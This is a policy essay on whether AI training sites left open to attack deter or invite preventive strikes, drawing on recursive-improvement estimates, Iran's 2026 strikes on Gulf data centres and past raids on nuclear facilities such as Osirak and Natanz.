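A government worried about a rival's training run has two reasons to delay a strike. If no copies of the model are stored elsewhere, a strike destroys one more day of training for each day the government waits. The government also learns more by waiting, because the developer accumulates test results and foreign intelligence agencies have more time to obtain them. If the model turns out to be ordinary, the government can leave it alone and avoid a needless crisis.

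Both reasons disappear when the run ends. In the table, a strike on day 119 delays the model by 484 days, but a strike a few days later may not delay it at all. A government that has waited four months then has to decide within days whether to strike.

The government would also know only roughly when the run would finish, unless the two sides had arranged to tell each other. Suppose it thinks the run will end between day 100 and day 140, with every day equally likely, and that the owner will copy the weights elsewhere as soon as it does. The government can wait until day 100 without risk. After that, each day of waiting adds one day to the delay a strike would cause, but also carries at least a one in 40 chance that the strike will come too late. The expected delay falls from 465 days if it strikes on day 100 to about 254 days if it waits until day 119. Waiting past day 100 would make sense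 only if the government might learn something important by doing so.

The developer can foresee that the rival may want to strike before the run finishes. It might keep the finishing date secret, send copies elsewhere early, or end the run sooner than planned and accept a weaker model. It might also skip safety tests that would keep the finished model at the exposed site for a few more weeks. These steps protect the project but make the rival less sure how much time it has. If the developer could finish as early as day 80, the rival could safely wait only until then, and it would have to decide with less evidence about what the model could do.

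Reassurances would not help much. Fearon shows that when a state loses nothing by making an announcement, it will say whatever gets it the best treatment, so its rival learns nothing from the announcement. A developer would say its model was harmless whether or not it was dangerous.

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction can reasonably reply that if both governments can foresee a strike in the last weeks of a training run, a state has reason not to start a dash. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state intending one must assume its competitors will disable its project "before it nears completion". The pressure to strike in those last weeks would then arise only after deterrence had failed.

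A crisis could also arise by mistake. Companies train new models all the time for commercial reasons, and nobody expects them to stop. A rival may be unable to tell one of these runs from a dash until late in the run, when the pressure to strike is greatest. Deterrence does not prevent this kind of crisis, because the owner does not think it is doing anything that warrants a strike.

### Whether training really ends

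Training no longer quite fits the assumption so far that a model becomes dangerous on the single day its run finishes. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage describes two stages. A model first learns language and facts from a large part of the internet. Developers then train it by trial and error on harder and harder problems. This second stage can continue after the model's release, so a model that has finished its main run may still improve a great deal.

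If a model's abilities grow in many steps, no single day is a rival's last chance to strike. Powell's condition for war depends on how much power shifts in one round of bargaining, meaning the time it takes the two governments to make and answer an offer. In the earlier example, a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize made sense if power shifted by more than 11 percentage points. A rise of 30 points would meet that condition in a single round but not if spread evenly over six, although a patient government might add up the shifts and attack anyway. A gradual rise also gives the stronger state time to make concessions and its rival time to benefit from them.

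Finished weights also need chips before they can change the balance of power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human, which would be equivalent to a million researchers. If a strike left the owner with enough chips for only 200 copies, it would still have the equivalent of 20,000 researchers. That estimate doesn't include the chips that the AI's experiments would need.

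A strike could therefore still matter a great deal after the weights had been copied, so the end of the run is less of a deadline. A government that knows it could cut its rival's AI workforce by 98 per cent next month has less reason to strike this month. To that extent exposure eases the commitment problem, because the other government could still destroy much of the owner's new strength.

This reassurance fails if the model can do decisive damage with little computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues say advanced AI might produce a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Once the model had helped design such a weapon, its owner might not need a large data centre to use the weapon. The reassurance would also weaken if the owner spread its chips over many smaller sites as soon as the run finished.

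The rival may also learn too late that the model exists. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that when METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, reviewed Anthropic's work in 2026, it saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any the company had released. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A government that judged its rival by the models on sale would be relying on out-of-date information.

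A government might have a motive to attack even without a closing window. Powell describes a state that has to keep paying for the forces that deter its rival. If paying indefinitely would cost more than trying once to remove the threat, the state may prefer to fight. A state that could keep pace with its rival only by building ever larger data centres might reason this way, and an attack would look cheaper if the rival's sites were exposed.

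### How fast AI could improve itself

The pressure to strike would be much greater if a finished model could quickly build a better one in an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja paraphrase Abecassis as saying that a recursion could take days to weeks, and contrast this with a range of months to years. Abecassis gives no figure in his essay for MIRI, but he notes that some people find it plausible that a recursion could be over before a rival had identified it and responded.

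Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a government needs three and a half months to notice a dash, decide what to do and act. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a recursion that made research ten times as fast would fit a decade of AI development into a year. The rival would then make almost three years of progress, at the old pace, before the government acted. If research were only twice as fast, it would make seven months of progress. A government might accept a rival gaining seven months in that time, but it would be much less likely to accept three years.

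METR's review gives the best available estimate of how fast AI is now improving. After 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal test scores and data on how the company trains its models, METR's staff concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR credited AI with about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence for that number from the public version, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

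METR also found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles that would slow progress over the following year, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* (2026), a Romanian news report. But it said AI could not yet make major contributions entirely by itself at the essential stages of training.

Other evidence from 2026 also suggests that AI is far from doing the research alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 per cent of the time at launching them. OpenAI was measuring its own products, and it says humans are still central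 to the work.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a harder test by Epoch AI. Its researchers asked AI models to discover something as good as a training technique that humans had recently invented and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, although the models used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments. The test covered only one technique, and the results are early.

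Limited computing power may also slow a recursion. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI speeds up research work but does not by itself supply more chips or data. Experiments still share the same limited computing power, and researchers find the easiest ideas first. Since overall progress has doubled despite these limits, Linch concludes that AI must already have far more than doubled the speed of the research work. But if chips do limit the pace, a strike on a large data centre would slow a recursion as well as a training run, and a rival would have more time to strike effectively.

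For now, the evidence fits Hendrycks and Khoja's months to years better than days to weeks. A doubling of the pace is far short of the tenfold increase that would make waiting a few months intolerable. But the pace could change quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that it is uncertain how far and how fast AI research will be automated, and warns that progress could outrun the ability to measure what AI systems can do.

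Abecassis also objects that AI will speed up research smoothly, so a recursion may have no clear starting point. The METR review suggests otherwise, since Anthropic's test scores began to rise about twice as steeply around October 2025. But a clear change is of little use to a rival that cannot see it, and the public learned of this one only in November 2026, after outsiders had spent weeks with the company's own data. A foreign government might have noticed sooner through spying, but it would have had less information than METR did.

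Abecassis wants governments to act much earlier, by limiting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals would then argue about buildings and chip deliveries, which they can see, long before anyone had to decide what to do in the last weeks of a run. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### A long approach or a quick one

Sarah Kreps thinks a long wait would be dangerous. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while governments are unsure of their rivals' capabilities and intentions. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI quickly would shorten this uncertain period, provided governments could see enough of one another's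 progress. She also hopes that AGI could help governments foresee how a rival would react in a crisis.

A longer period of uncertainty gives governments more time to strike by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a mistaken strike is 1 per cent in each month. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Over 15 years the chance of at least one mistaken strike would be about 84 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent over two years. A two-year approach would be more dangerous than a 15-year one only if its monthly risk were above about 7 per cent.

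Brundage argues in the same volume that high-speed competition makes companies and governments neglect safety and security, and that the pace of change makes international crises likely. Developers hurrying to finish a training run before a rival could strike would be under this kind of pressure. He also predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, a slow approach will be possible only if governments impose one.

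Kreps's argument is also weak because it blames miscalculation. Better information does make miscalculation less likely, but in Fearon's account governments can fight a preventive war even when they understand each other perfectly. If China could see that an American project would put the United States permanently ahead within two months, it would have more reason to strike than if it were unsure. A quick and open approach would be safer only if the shift in power that governments saw was small enough to bargain over.

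## What strikes do to data centres and how fast compute returns

How far a strike sets a rival back depends largely on how soon the rival regains equivalent compute. If compute returns quickly, a government gains little by striking first, so exposed sites should be safer in a crisis. But threatening a site that its owner can soon replace does less to deter that owner. Nobody has yet had to rebuild a giant AI training site after an attack. The nearest case is Iran's attack on ordinary Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

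### What Iran hit and what failed

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran fired drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American forces. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, publicly logged what happened to its sites. On 1 March "objects" struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, and the fire brigade cut off the power. Within two days AWS confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE facilities directly and that another had damaged a facility in Bahrain by striking nearby. The Stack thought this was the first physical attack on a data centre belonging to one of the largest cloud companies. Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

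Cloud companies plan for the loss of a data centre. Amazon divides each region into at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another, as AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains. In the UAE, Amazon's main storage service kept working after the first zone failed, because Amazon had designed it to survive the loss of one zone. When a second zone lost power less than a day later, many storage requests failed and customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region. Banking, payment, ride-sharing and food delivery services broke down, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline.

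Amazon's estimates of the recovery time grew steadily longer.

| Date in 2026 | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery in the UAE is several hours away |
| 2 March | Recovery will take at least a day |
| 30 April | Restoring normal operations in the UAE and Bahrain will take several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones, is beyond recovery |

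In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS still listed most services in both regions as disrupted in its log. Amazon had promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

The customers' work came back much faster than the buildings did. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that most customers had moved to other regions before the losses became permanent, many by using backups. Customers who had kept the only copy of their data at a damaged site lost it, and a partly trained AI model stored that way would be lost too.

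Eight months is not a reliable guide to how long a government would need to restore an AI project. Amazon was repairing buildings in a war zone, where it had to wait for local authorities and keep its staff safe. It could also serve its customers from other continents, so it had little reason to take risks. A government that had lost its most important AI project would probably work faster. But Iran did this damage with a few drones, and a major power could do far more.

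### The threats that followed

On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy facilities of 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle, "in exchange for every assassination in Iran", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IRGC Threatens 18 US Firms as Middle East Conflict Deepens*. Quartz reported that the threat covered sites in the Middle East, not the United States, and that the Guards accused American technology and AI companies of helping to find targets for the killing of Iranian leaders. Iran then claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's government called this "fake news" but acknowledged an incident a day later, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*.

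In early April the Guards threatened an AI site by name for the first time, as TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported. The site, Stargate UAE, was still under construction. Iran said it would attack if the United States carried out its own threat against Iranian power plants. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) warned that the danger remained after a ceasefire.

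Iran was using the site as a hostage, in Schelling's sense, to protect power plants that have nothing to do with AI. Similarly, if China and the United States agreed to leave their sites open to attack only to discourage capability dashes, either could then threaten the other's sites in a dispute over Taiwan or trade. Even if the agreement forbade such threats, the sites would be just as easy to hit.

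The UAE responded by planning to make its sites less exposed. It had intended to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites six anonymous people familiar with the plans who said it was reconsidering, four of whom said it would now probably build a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering air defences and putting some facilities underground. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* adds that they might put the facilities with the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, said that work was going ahead as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision.

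If the reports are right, the UAE, the first country to have data centres bombed, is considering nearly everything that an exposure agreement would forbid. Its choice suggests how hard it would be to keep sites exposed after an attack, but it does not show what Washington or Beijing would do, because the UAE is not racing anyone for superintelligence. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* points out that spreading chips over distant sites makes training a very large model slower and more expensive, because the chips must exchange data constantly.

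### How long a large AI site takes to replace

A struck project can regain compute by moving to an existing site, or its owner can build a new one.

Moving a project to another site is quicker than rebuilding. If an attack destroyed New Carlisle, the largest site, and the American government gave the project Colossus 2, the next largest, the project would have about 91 per cent as much power as before. But New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own chips and Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's, so engineers would have to adapt their software. The sites also serve rival companies, and the company using Colossus 2 would lose the use of it. The government might need emergency powers and would probably have to pay compensation. The move would probably take weeks or a few months.

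Spare capacity runs out as more sites are lost. On the day of the first strike in the UAE, AWS warned that customers might have to wait longer for servers in the undamaged zones because so many others were moving there. Mike Chapple, a professor of information technology, told AP that losing one data centre matters little to Amazon but that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for the work. The AI industry has little spare capacity even in peacetime. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce compute is.

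Building a new site takes longer, and how long depends on what survived the attack. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an existing factory building and brought in portable generators because the grid could not supply enough power in time. At Stargate UAE, a more ordinary example, construction of the first gigawatt began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to Reuters. Epoch AI has estimated that companies can build gigawatt sites in two years or less. A new grid connection of that size can take several years, so an owner whose connection survived would save a lot of time.

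Chips would probably be a bigger obstacle to rebuilding than money. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt at $30 billion, about 14 per cent of the $220 billion Amazon plans to invest in 2026. An advanced chip takes months to manufacture, and customers order most of the supply well in advance. The United States could send chips to the struck project under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. China could also redirect chips within its borders, but American export controls limit how many advanced chips it can buy, and its own factories cannot yet make up the difference. China would therefore probably need longer than the United States to replace a large site, even though it can build power plants and buildings quickly.

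The range of rebuild times differs between countries. I think an American project that lost one site but had a copy of its model elsewhere could resume within one to six months, and that replacing the lost capacity would take one to two years. If many sites were lost at once, the one-to-two-year estimate would apply.

Even an exact replacement might not restore a project's position. If the largest sites kept growing at their recent pace, then by the time an owner had spent 14 months rebuilding an identical site, the largest site in the world would have four times its computing power.

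### When a delay changes the order of the race

Whether such a delay matters depends on how far apart the rivals are. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. But the estimate covers only released models. The internal models that METR saw at Anthropic suggest that the American lead may be longer, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

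Suppose that a strike stops the leader completely for a time, while its rival continues at the same pace.

| Delay to the leader | If the leader was 4 months ahead | If the leader was 7 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Leader still ahead by 1 month | Leader still ahead by 4 months |
| 6 months | Rival ahead by 2 months | Leader still ahead by 1 month |
| 18 months | Rival ahead by 14 months | Rival ahead by 11 months |

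A three-month delay leaves the order unchanged in both cases, and an 18-month delay reverses it in both. The result of a six-month delay depends on a three-month difference in the lead, which intelligence agencies would struggle to measure.

A strike on one site would not stop the leader completely, because its researchers could keep working at smaller sites. If the leader continued at half speed during an 18-month rebuild, it would lose only nine months of progress. A rival that started four months behind would then be five months ahead instead of 14, and one that started seven months behind would be two months ahead instead of 11. To overturn a seven-month lead, the rival would need to cause a rebuild of more than 14 months.

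The victim might also strike back. If both sides lost 18 months, the leader would keep its lead. If the United States lost six months and China lost 18, an American lead of seven months would grow to 19. China would then have made its position much worse by attacking, unless it could hide its responsibility and so avoid retaliation. The side that rebuilds faster has less to fear from an exchange of strikes, so the two sides would not be equally vulnerable even if both promised to leave their sites exposed.

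Supporters of MAIM could reasonably object that a strike can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change who leads the race. A government that fears superintelligence in anyone's hands would value a three-month delay because it could use the time to negotiate. But a strike is a bad way to open negotiations, and after three months the rival would be angry and would have rebuilt.

### Fast rebuilding makes a strike less useful and a threat weaker

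One of the earlier examples illustrates both effects. An attack cost the attacker 10, the victim had an even chance of hitting back, and a state did better by striking, whatever it believed about its rival. Suppose those payoffs assumed that a lost site took 18 months to replace. If it took three months, the gains and losses from disabled sites might shrink to a sixth, while the other cost of attacking stayed at 10. Striking would then be worth −7.5 and waiting −10*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival will strike. The state would do better by striking only if *p* was above 75 per cent.

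The threat against a dash weakens for the same reason. In the example of a state that races alone, a successful dash was worth 4, holding back 3 and a failed dash 1. If a failed dash set the state back only a sixth as much compared with holding back, it would be worth about 2.67.

| | 18-month rebuild | 3-month rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion needed to justify a first strike | None | Above 75% |
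| How often sabotage must succeed to deter a dash | More than 33% | More than 75% |

The second row probably exaggerates the change, because a state whose dash fails has wasted money and alarmed its rivals however quickly it can rebuild. The direction of the change is still clear, and it is awkward for both camps. Critics who want crises to be safer should welcome fast rebuilding, but it undermines the threat that supporters rely on to prevent a dash.

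A rebuild time longer than the leader's lead makes the leader afraid to start a dash, but it also makes a strike on the leader attractive. A shorter rebuild time removes both effects, so no rebuild time deters a dash without also encouraging a strike, as supporters want. Because the lead is currently uncertain, neither government can be sure whether rebuilding would take longer than the lead.

Fast rebuilding could also lead to more strikes. A government that wanted to hold its rival back for 18 months would need one strike if rebuilding took 18 months, but six if it took three months. If each strike carried a 5 per cent risk of starting a wider war, six would carry a combined risk of about 26 per cent. If Barnett and Scher are right to doubt that sabotage can be repeated indefinitely, the attacker might also have to use more force each time.

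If a rival could move a project from New Carlisle to Colossus 2 within weeks, the attacker would have a reason to disable both at once, along with anything else the rival would need in order to rebuild. That would be a much larger attack, on a scale that Mazarr thinks neither country could manage without nuclear weapons. The hope that a strike would stay limited to one exposed site is therefore most realistic when replacement is slow, which is also when a first strike achieves most.

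### What a rebuilding guarantee would need

Two governments could promise that a state would quickly get its compute back if its rival attacked without good reason, but not if the state had really begun a dash. This might make a strike on an innocent project pointless while keeping the threat against a dash. Nobody appears to have proposed such a guarantee for AI. The nearest idea is Mueller's suggestion that a state keep spare capacity in allied countries, but that would protect the state's projects whether or not it had begun a dash.

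A guarantee would need a reserve of compute outside the control of both rivals. To replace the largest site, the reserve would have to supply about a gigawatt, which would cost some $30 billion at the price of Stargate UAE. It could rent out its chips for commercial work, provided it could recall them at short notice. It would also have to keep buying new chips to match the growth of the largest sites. The country that hosted the reserve might become a target itself, as the UAE did.

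Insurance would be simpler but less useful. Commercial policies commonly exclude war, so governments would have to back the scheme. A payment would not help much while chips were scarce, but it would help more if the policy also gave the victim priority for new chips.

Nuclear energy offers a partial precedent for an AI chip reserve. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that a member state can buy if its normal supply fails and it is complying with its inspection obligations. An AI reserve would need a similar test of whether the victim had been making a dash, and somebody would have to apply it quickly. If the victim had a four-month lead and the ruling took five months, the lead would be gone before any chips arrived. The United States would also have to accept that the reserve might supply advanced chips to a Chinese company, which its export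 controls exist to prevent.

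## What followed strikes on exposed nuclear facilities

Nobody has yet bombed a data centre to stop an AI project, but governments have bombed nuclear facilities to keep a rival from getting a weapon. Some of those facilities were easy to see and hit, and open to foreign inspectors. The strikes on them are the closest historical test of what happens when preventive strikes are easy.

A nuclear bomb requires either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a reactor, and chemists can extract it. Enrichment, usually done in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges, raises the share of a rare form of uranium, U-235, to about 90 per cent. A reactor is one large building, and bombing it once it is running can spread radioactive material. Centrifuges fit into ordinary buildings or tunnels, so a country can scatter and hide them.

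In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written in about 2012, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of them took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Only two of the attacks he counted came without warning in peacetime, and Israel carried out both.

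### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France in 1975 and built it above ground near Baghdad. French technicians worked there all the time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, sent inspectors. Israel first tried to stop the project covertly. According to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores in France in 1979 and may have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. These steps resemble the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder, and when they failed, Israel moved up to an air strike.

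On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, but no Israelis. Israel timed the raid to come before the reactor started up. Its government said afterwards that the reactor would have been running within months, and that bombing it then would have spread radioactivity over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also faced an election three weeks later, against an opponent he expected to be less willing to attack.

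The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, and the United States held up deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel for a few months. Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, did not hit back at the time. Ten years later, during the Gulf War, it fired missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed.

### Whether the raid on Osirak worked

For years many politicians credited the raid with preventing Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons. Reiter disagrees, partly because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. He collected estimates of how much it could have produced in a year. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, so the last column shows 5 divided by each estimate, which is the minimum number of years needed to produce enough for one bomb.

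| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | About 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | About 2 kg | 2½ years |
| French government | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli government | About 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a later defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The attacker's estimate was the most alarming of the four made around the time of the raid, and it was eight times the CIA's. The estimates differed this much even though the reactor's design was known and French engineers had built it and still worked there. Governments judging a rival's AI project from outside would probably disagree by more.

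Reiter also argues that Iraq could not have diverted the plutonium in secret. For a single bomb, reactor staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. They would also have needed much more fuel than normal research required, and France, the supplier, would have noticed and cut it off.

The raid also led Saddam to release the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison and put him to work on a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections, so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. By 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have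 had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

Tamsett draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Iraq had no bomb by 1991, and he thinks this was because the raid forced it to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved much harder. Reiter answers that Iraq had not yet worked out how to design a weapon, which would have held it back whatever material it used.

Braut-Hegghammer, who uses newer Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*, accepts part of each argument. The raid pushed Iraq on to a slower technical route, but it also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, and within a decade Iraq was nearly able to build a bomb. Reiter believes that Saddam had already ordered a bomb in 1979, but he relies on the memoirs of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several people have accused of exaggerating. Braut-Hegghammer's account seems more reliable.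 On either account, the raid delayed Iraq on one route but made it more determined, and the war over Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981, ended the programme.

An attack can succeed as a military operation and still leave the attacker less secure in the long run. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this the "preventive war paradox", as Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains. Exposure makes the paradox worse. Israel could destroy Osirak easily because the reactor stood in the open, and Iraq learned from the raid not to build in the open again. When American aircraft attacked Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1991, some escaped because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. If China or the United States used an exposure agreement to disable the other's AI site, the victim would have the same reason to hide its next one, so the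 attacker might be able to use such an agreement only once.

### Bushehr and al-Kibar

Iraq's raids on Bushehr had little to do with stopping Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Iran was building a power station there with West German help when Iraqi aircraft first struck it on 24 March 1984. Iraq struck it several more times before the war ended in 1988, although the IAEA had passed a resolution against such strikes with Iran's backing. The timing of the raids is not explained by any start-up date. Iraq was bombing Iran's industry in general, and the unfinished plant was a large, expensive target within range. The West German builders did not return after the war, and Russia eventually finished the station, which began to supply electricity in 2011.

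Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor within days of Iraq's invasion in 1980, causing minor damage, even though its own unfinished plant at Bushehr was exposed to Iraqi air attack. Mutual exposure did not restrain either side. The case suggests that exposed AI sites would become ordinary targets once a war began for some other reason. It does not show that mutual exposure would fail in a crisis, because the two countries were already fighting a full-scale war.

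Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help and had not declared it to the IAEA. The building was disguised but poorly defended, since air defences there would have attracted attention. When Israel found it, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the air force could have destroyed it, "no sweat", but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would have produced a severe reaction. Israel destroyed the reactor in September 2007, before it had started up.

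After Israel's raid on its reactor, Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not retaliate. Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned Israel. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria's president to do nothing. There is no public evidence that Syria ever rebuilt the reactor.

Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's reactor is the best example for those who want strikes to be easy. Israel lost almost nothing, and the strike seems to have ended the programme. That was possible because Syria had one reactor and could not build another without foreign help. Iraq also had one essential site when Israel bombed it in 1981, but it had thousands of scientists it could recruit for a different route to a bomb. A country that makes its own chips and trains its own engineers would be much more like Iraq than Syria. Israel also did not acknowledge the Syrian strike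 for 11 years, and an attack on a gigawatt data centre in Indiana could not be kept quiet like that.

### Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, June 2025

Iran's programme was harder to destroy. It enriched uranium in underground halls at Natanz and inside a mountain at Fordow, and stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan. But IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day, so the programme was both physically protected and open to view.

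On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing that morning. Israel said Iran was close to a bomb. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile verification* reported that the IAEA had said before the war that it had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later.

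Unlike Iraq and Syria, Iran retaliated immediately. It fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving notice, several at an American base in Qatar. Israel had presumably expected retaliation but attacked anyway.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to get a bomb, but that a country with the necessary knowledge can rebuild. Iran said it had stopped enriching because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

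But bombing the plants did not destroy all the uranium they had already enriched. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency and Western governments believed that most of it had survived, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). Enrichment plants and data centres are both large and easy to find, but what they produce, a stock of uranium or a file of model weights, is small enough to move. Destroying the plants still served a purpose, because uranium at 60 per cent needs centrifuges before it can be used in an ordinary bomb, just as weights need chips. But the attackers were left worrying about a stockpile they could no longer see.

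### What the 2026 war added

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026, and Grossi attended to advise on inspections. The next day the IAEA reported vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in the war that led Iran to bomb Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. President Trump has repeatedly said the purpose was to stop Iran from making a nuclear weapon.

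New damage to nuclear sites was modest. On 2 March Grossi told the IAEA's board that he had no sign of new damage, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran’s nuclear sites were hit, IAEA says* (2026). A day later, satellite pictures showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) also lists severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) noted that the agency's assessment of the programme showed no major change after three months of war.

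After June 2025 Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites but let them into some others. Since February 2026 they have seen only the Bushehr power station. In November the IAEA still did not know where Iran's fourth enrichment plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that Iran's highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) names Fordow, an older tunnel at Natanz and a site called Pickaxe Mountain as places other than Isfahan where Iran may have put some of it.

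Iran linked its refusal to admit inspectors to the strikes and the threat of more. It told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities again, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the agency probably wanted to see the bombed sites to judge how well American weapons had worked, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) reported. The accusation may be unfair, and Iran has other reasons for secrecy, but an inspector's account of what survived would help anyone planning another attack. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026), and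 by late November Iran had still not let the inspectors back in.

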